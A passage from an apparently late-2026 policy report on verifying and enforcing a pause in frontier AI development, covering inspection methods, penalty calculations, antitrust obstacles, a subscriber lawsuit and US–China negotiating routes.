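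Checks between governments have to be stronger, because a state can hide buildings, intercept deliveries and order its citizens to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and later use tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to distinguish training from inference. But rivals may never trust the same chips. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a proposal based on physical inspection instead. Each side would keep its own hardware, and data would pass through optical splitters, which can copy the signal to a second cable.

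None of this equipment is in place on the scale a treaty would require. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could check some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. They would have to install specialised devices and build a data centre that both sides had verified, where computers could check sensitive records without revealing them. AI Futures Project warns that if governments agreed to pause before preparing any of this, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips to reassure the other.

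The checks are at different stages:

| Check | What it could reveal | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Forbidden jobs and misleading labels | Working at Anthropic and in pilots at OpenAI, but not enforcing a pause |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Could begin quickly, but need legal protection |
| Compute accounting | Missing chips and unexplained computing time | Possible now with company records, but harder across borders |
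| Software proofs of which jobs ran | False declarations | Need further development |
| Devices on data centre cables | Training disguised as customer service | Probably a few years away at treaty scale |
| Chips that rival states both trust | The use of each chip | May never be acceptable |

An American pause could start with the first three. A pause with China could begin with inspectors and a crude shutdown of chips, but it would need better equipment before either side could safely switch most of the chips back on.

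### How large should the penalty be?

Detection deters cheating only if the penalty is large enough. By the earlier rule for racing teams, if a cheat keeps its gain, the penalty P must exceed the gain G divided by d, the chance that inspectors prove the offence:

P > G/d

Suppose secret training during a pause would be worth $5 billion to a company. A $6 billion fine is larger than the gain, but if the chance of detection is 25%, the company expects to pay only $1.5 billion and comes out $3.5 billion ahead. The fine has to be more than $20 billion. If the authority can also take away the gain, for example by deleting the secretly trained model, the fine can be somewhat smaller:

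| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the company keeps the gain | Fine needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| 25% | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 90% | $5.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

Improving inspection is often a cheaper way to deter cheating than raising the fine. If a single check has a 30% chance of catching a cheat, the fine needed to deter cheating is about $17 billion. Three independent checks with the same chance would together catch 66% of cheats and reduce the required fine to $7.6 billion. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a company that can deceive its evaluators may also be able to deceive its accountants.

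Very large fines might keep honest companies from joining. If investigators wrongly convict an honest company 1% of the time, a $20 billion fine costs it an average of $200 million per pause. Requiring stronger proof would protect honest companies, but it would also let more cheats escape, so the fine would have to rise again. And a company that believes a secret training run will win it the race may value the gain at more than everything it owns. No fine can deter that company, because it cannot pay more than it has. The authority would have to find the model and take it away before the company could use it.

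An AI authority could also impose penalties in months of lost development time, much as Formula One's stewards impose them in seconds. If cheating would gain a company three months and inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, deterring it would require making a company they catch stop for more than a year while its rivals continued. The length of such a stop is easier to calculate than the dollar value of a lead, but the stop might bankrupt a small developer, and a government might not want to impose it on one of its own leading companies. Companies would take this reluctance into account, so a government that proved half of all cheating but punished only half of what it proved would need penalties as large as if it caught and punished only a quarter.

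## Could rival companies and rival governments bind themselves to a pause?

Fines and forced stops require someone with authority over every competitor. American companies could create that authority by signing a contract, but a contract between rivals to stop work may be illegal. Governments can lawfully promise each other to pause, but no court could force the United States or China to keep that promise.

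### How competition law treats an agreement to stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust (competition) law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means the court does not consider whether the companies had a good reason. For example, if three cement makers agreed to shut their kilns for a month, a court would not accept cleaner air as a defense.

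Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are usually per se illegal. A joint AI pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

A court might still apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, because a sport cannot exist unless rivals agree on some rules. The same reasoning would help racing teams defend an agreement to slow down behind a safety car. It would help AI companies less, because each can make a product without the others. Courts are also reluctant to condemn unfamiliar arrangements automatically, so the companies could argue that judges have no experience of AI pauses.

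Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Lawfare, 2026), Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and treble damages (three times the plaintiffs' loss).

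The risk depends mainly on whether rivals have made an agreement. Felstead applies this test to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

| Version | What a plaintiff could point to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Separate decisions by each company | Low |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, under which one company's failed test stops its rivals | Uncertain, but lower if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion |
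| Pausing agreement | A contract between rivals to stop work | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Pausing requirements | Obedience to a law | None |

Companies can legally slow down at the same time if each decides independently. David Sacks says they don't need Washington's permission, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. He is right about a company slowing down alone, but that is what companies are least willing to do. Written commitments, notices of failed tests, inspections and penalties would all make a joint pause more reliable, but a plaintiff could use any of them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

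In June, Anthropic promised to pause if its rivals verifiably did. The promise by itself is one company's policy, but if a rival publicly accepts it, a plaintiff may call the exchange an agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made roughly this argument in a federal lawsuit on 18 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They cite the employees' July statement as evidence that coordination began earlier.

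The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between the companies, but accept that each company may slow down alone and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one.

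The case is weakest on whether the companies agreed to anything. Musk's "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceX to a pause, and none of the four companies had said how much it would slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. But they sued six days after the essay appeared, so companies can face legal costs for discussing a pause long before they begin one.

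Damages could be large. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $20 a month during a six-month pause, for a total of $6 billion. If a court found that the pause had made the service 5% less valuable, the damages would be $300 million, which the court would triple to $900 million. The largest AI companies could afford this, but their lawyers would point out that they could avoid the risk by refusing to cooperate.

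Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had already refused to join the push for pacing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Zuckerberg cited liability and competition, the argument the plaintiffs now use against his rivals. Antitrust law therefore gives a company that wants to keep racing a respectable reason not to join a pause.

### Would a pause be a cartel?

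AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration accuses the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead.

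The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Anthropic can afford the staff to comply with complex safety rules but a ten-person start-up cannot. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself and remarks that Amodei is worried about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

The accusation has a sound economic basis. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on research, mainly to keep up with each other. If they both halve their spending, each saves $5 billion a year and keeps its customers, who get better models more slowly. Both would profit from this even if AI posed no danger. Their willingness to pause together is therefore weak evidence that they believe AI is dangerous.

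Supporters of a pause can reply that its terms would show whether it was a cartel. Cartel members want high prices, weak newcomers and a lasting agreement. A safety pause could leave companies free to undercut each other on price, exempt developers well below the frontier, and expire unless outside assessors renewed it. It could also require companies to put the research money they saved into safety work. The companies would be more convincing if they proposed such terms themselves.

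Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel would form, because Zuckerberg wants no part of one and technology executives are so competitive. If so, that is reassuring about cartels, but the same competitiveness would probably also keep the companies from maintaining a voluntary pause.

### Making a pause lawful

The cleanest remedy is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent. Congress has since received several bills that could lead to such a requirement but has passed none of them.

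Congress could instead amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which protects joint research by competitors. If companies notify the government of a research venture, courts judge it by the rule of reason, and the companies can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss. That limit would cut damages in the subscription example from $900 million to $300 million. The act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell or supply, so it probably would not cover a pause. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a defined safety trigger, last a limited time and follow a transparent, reviewable process.

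An exemption for sharing information would be easier to justify but would achieve less. Under a 2015 law, companies can warn each other about hacking threats without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted an equivalent for frontier AI. It would protect a developer that told its rivals about a failed test, but it might not protect the rivals if they then agreed to pause. The "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" that Amodei requested in September has the same problem, because it would cover talking about a pause but not holding one.

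Regulators could issue new antitrust guidelines without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. The old guidelines generally presumed that a joint research project was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. An AI pause could not meet this condition, because three serious competitors outside the pause would defeat its purpose. New guidelines would need to explain when a pause qualifies for the rule of reason.

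Companies could also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a proposed pause. The department might decline to answer, and Felstead suggests that this may be why the labs had not asked by 2025. Even a favourable letter would state only what the department currently intends. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue despite guidelines or a letter, so the September lawsuit could have gone ahead.

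Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might offer stronger protection. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it only as a subject for future research. Using it to slow AI development would require a president who wants a slowdown, and Trump has rejected the idea.

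Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, because the industry is already concentrated and regulators have good reason to distrust agreements between competitors. An American exemption also wouldn't protect companies from competition law in Europe and elsewhere.

### The Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls on all frontier labs to immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that is "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, did not intend the framework to replace government action, but thought AI was advancing faster than governments could respond.

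The press release from the California State Senate links the call to the Hugging Face breach and to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. The legislators' statement does not specify what would trigger a slowdown, how large it would be, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Those terms would make the framework useful but also riskier under antitrust law. A state can sometimes protect companies from antitrust liability by passing a law that replaces competition and then supervising them closely, but a public statement by five legislators provides neither the law nor the supervision.

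Nine days after the statement's date, the leaders of four big labs endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reported, but they did not announce joint terms. Alex Bores, one of the legislators, had already questioned the industry's sincerity. According to Axios, he wrote that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits.

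### Would China stop?

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the usual objection to an American pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump gave a similar reason for refusing to slow down, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

This is a strong objection to an American pause that doesn't bind China, but a much weaker one to a pause that starts only when both countries stop. A sceptic of the second kind has to argue that China would refuse to sign or would cheat. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is unlikely to join and that its interest in safeguards is mainly an attempt to reduce the American advantage. Goldstein also points out that Anthropic's June report on self-improvement never mentions China, although no global pause could work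 without Chinese participation.

The Chinese government reacted badly to the September proposals. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo did not necessarily reject every joint limit. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, and his plan would keep American controls on chip exports to China. Beijing had good reason to see his proposal as an attempt to keep China behind.

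Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already raised more detailed Chinese objections. It argues that companies could train models secretly in private data centres, and that several generations of models would appear while governments negotiated. It also notes that in May the US Defense Department agreed with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks. Chinese inspectors would presumably have no access to those networks.

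The Fudan paper cites a report that Anthropic sent engineers to help the National Security Agency design offensive hacking operations. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether a pause would stop that work too. American sceptics have a similar worry about secret training in China, so a pause would need inspections that both countries would find hard to accept.

### What the two governments have agreed

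The governments have made limited progress. After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

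None of this limits how either country trains AI. The incident channel could still become part of a pause, because each government would need a quick way to tell the other that a model had crossed a threshold. But a warning is easy to distrust if the sender gives up nothing by sending it. If American officials reported a dangerous new capability and asked China to stop, Chinese officials might suspect a trick to protect the American lead. The Americans would need to provide evidence that Chinese experts could check but not use to build the same capability.

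### Three routes to a wider pause

The United States could slow its own companies first, make a reciprocal deal with China, or seek a treaty with many countries:

| Route | Who must agree | What it could restrain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic pacing first | The American government | Companies under American law | China can catch up |
| Reciprocal US–China deal | Two governments | Most current frontier development | Companies might move work to other countries |
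| Broad treaty | The United States, China and other countries with advanced chips | Development almost everywhere | Slow to negotiate and hard to enforce |

Domestic pacing is the easiest to start, but the American lead limits how much time it can gain. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its usual speed, while the follower continues at that usual speed. The follower catches up after L/(1 − s) months. By then, the leader has delayed its own progress by:

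(1 − s) × L/(1 − s) = L

A country with a six-month lead can therefore gain only six months before its rival catches up, whether it halts for six months or works at half speed for a year. It could gain more if the rival also slowed down because it had less to copy. But even if China would need about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, slowing domestic development would provide only the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

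Starting with American companies would still help in later talks with China, because American regulators would learn how to inspect AI companies and could show China a working system. A law that slowed American companies would also solve their antitrust problem.

Amodei would extend this approach to companies in other democracies. The Toda Peace Institute objects that frontier AI threatens people outside any such coalition. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. Giving those countries a say is fair, but a process open to every UN member would probably move much more slowly than AI.

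A deal between the United States and China would involve only two governments, and each could order its own companies to stop. They would also have to prevent companies from training models in third countries, most likely by controlling where chips go. Goldstein notes that a few companies dominate the supply, with Nvidia, AMD and Intel leading the market and TSMC of Taiwan making most advanced chips. But China is determined to build its own supply, so American control over chips may not last.

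An American president would also struggle to bind the country for long. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. A president can make an executive agreement without that vote, but the next president could abandon it. China's leaders could both join and leave an agreement more easily.

A broad treaty would leave fewer places where developers could evade a pause. The draft treaty described in the previous section would create a coalition led by the United States and China and let people keep using today's AI. Its drafters think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will does not exist and that better algorithms could weaken it. Waiting therefore makes the treaty harder to enforce, even if it makes governments more willing to sign.

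A deal between the United States and China could grow into a broader treaty. The two countries might begin with a short pause and their own inspectors, then require other countries to accept the same limits in return for advanced chips. Countries that had no part in writing the rules would probably resent this, as the Toda Peace Institute's argument suggests.

### Should the United States pause before a deal?

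Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want talks with China, but they disagree about what the United States should do in the meantime. Amodei would slow American development without pausing it and would keep the export controls. He believes careful choices can make the risks very small and that authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would pause first and then pursue a deal such as the broad treaty above. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development slowly and try to slow China down.

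Their main disagreement is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If a few extra months are enough, the United States might be able to use its lead to get them, and pausing first would be an unnecessary risk. If it takes many years, as Lifland believes, no domestic slowdown will be enough and a deal becomes essential. Nobody has shown how long the work will take, so confidence on either side is hard to justify.

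They also disagree about whether pausing first would help the leader get a deal. A leader that gives up some of its lead makes a more convincing offer than one that only promises to slow down later. Suppose a two-month pause would shorten the United States' lead by two months, and a deal would be worth as much to it as 20 months of lead. Pausing first is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a deal by more than 10 percentage points. But China might do better by prolonging the talks while it caught up. The United States could limit how much of its lead it lost this way by setting a fixed end date and extending the pause only if China also stopped.

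Anthropic attributes the American advantage in computing power partly to export controls, though the Washington Examiner doubts that the controls have secured it at all. The controls also give China reason to think that the United States wants to keep it behind permanently. If they do matter to China, the United States could offer to relax them in return for verified limits on training. Releasing the chips in stages, into data centres under inspection, would be safer because the United States could not easily take them back.

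### What could each side check?

Several of the promises that the governments might make differ greatly in how easy they are to verify:

| Promise | Could the other country check it? | Possible response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Only if news leaks or the incident affects foreigners | Publish the evidence and share fewer warnings |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Hardly at all in peacetime | Drop the same restriction |
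| Stop large training runs in declared data centres | Yes, with inspectors and suitable equipment | Resume training |
| Have no secret data centres | Partly, from chip sales, electricity use and satellite images | Resume training and restrict exports |
| Stop dangerous research | Poorly, mainly through witnesses and spies | Resume research |

So far, the two governments have mainly discussed the promises in the top two rows, which are among the hardest to check. A limit on large training runs would require much more intrusive inspections, but it would give each side better evidence that the other was complying.

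If one country cheated, the other could resume training, which would stop the cheat from gaining more ground but would not restore the original positions. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when both countries stop, and China trains secretly for three months at its usual speed before American inspectors find out. The American lead shrinks to three months and stays there if both countries then train at the same speed. If the United States had cheated for three months instead, its lead would have grown to nine months.

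If one country cheated by training models during the pause, an agreement could keep its data centres closed while the other country trained for the same length of time. This would restore the six-month gap, but both countries would then have more dangerous models. The country that cheated would also have to accept inspections after being caught, and it might do so only if it wanted to save the agreement.

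The United States could also respond by stopping sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, and China could respond by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, as it did in 2025. These measures would hurt both economies and would take effect slowly compared with a secret training run already under way.

The agreement would also need a rule for suspected cheating. If either country could resume training whenever it felt suspicious, the pause would be little more than voluntary. If it had to prove the breach first, the cheat could keep training during the investigation, and the accuser might have to reveal its spies. A compromise is to require the suspected country to admit inspectors within, say, seven days, and to let the other resume if it refuses. If L is six months, a week's delay would lose the United States about 4% of its lead, a small loss compared with letting the agreement collapse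 over a false alarm.
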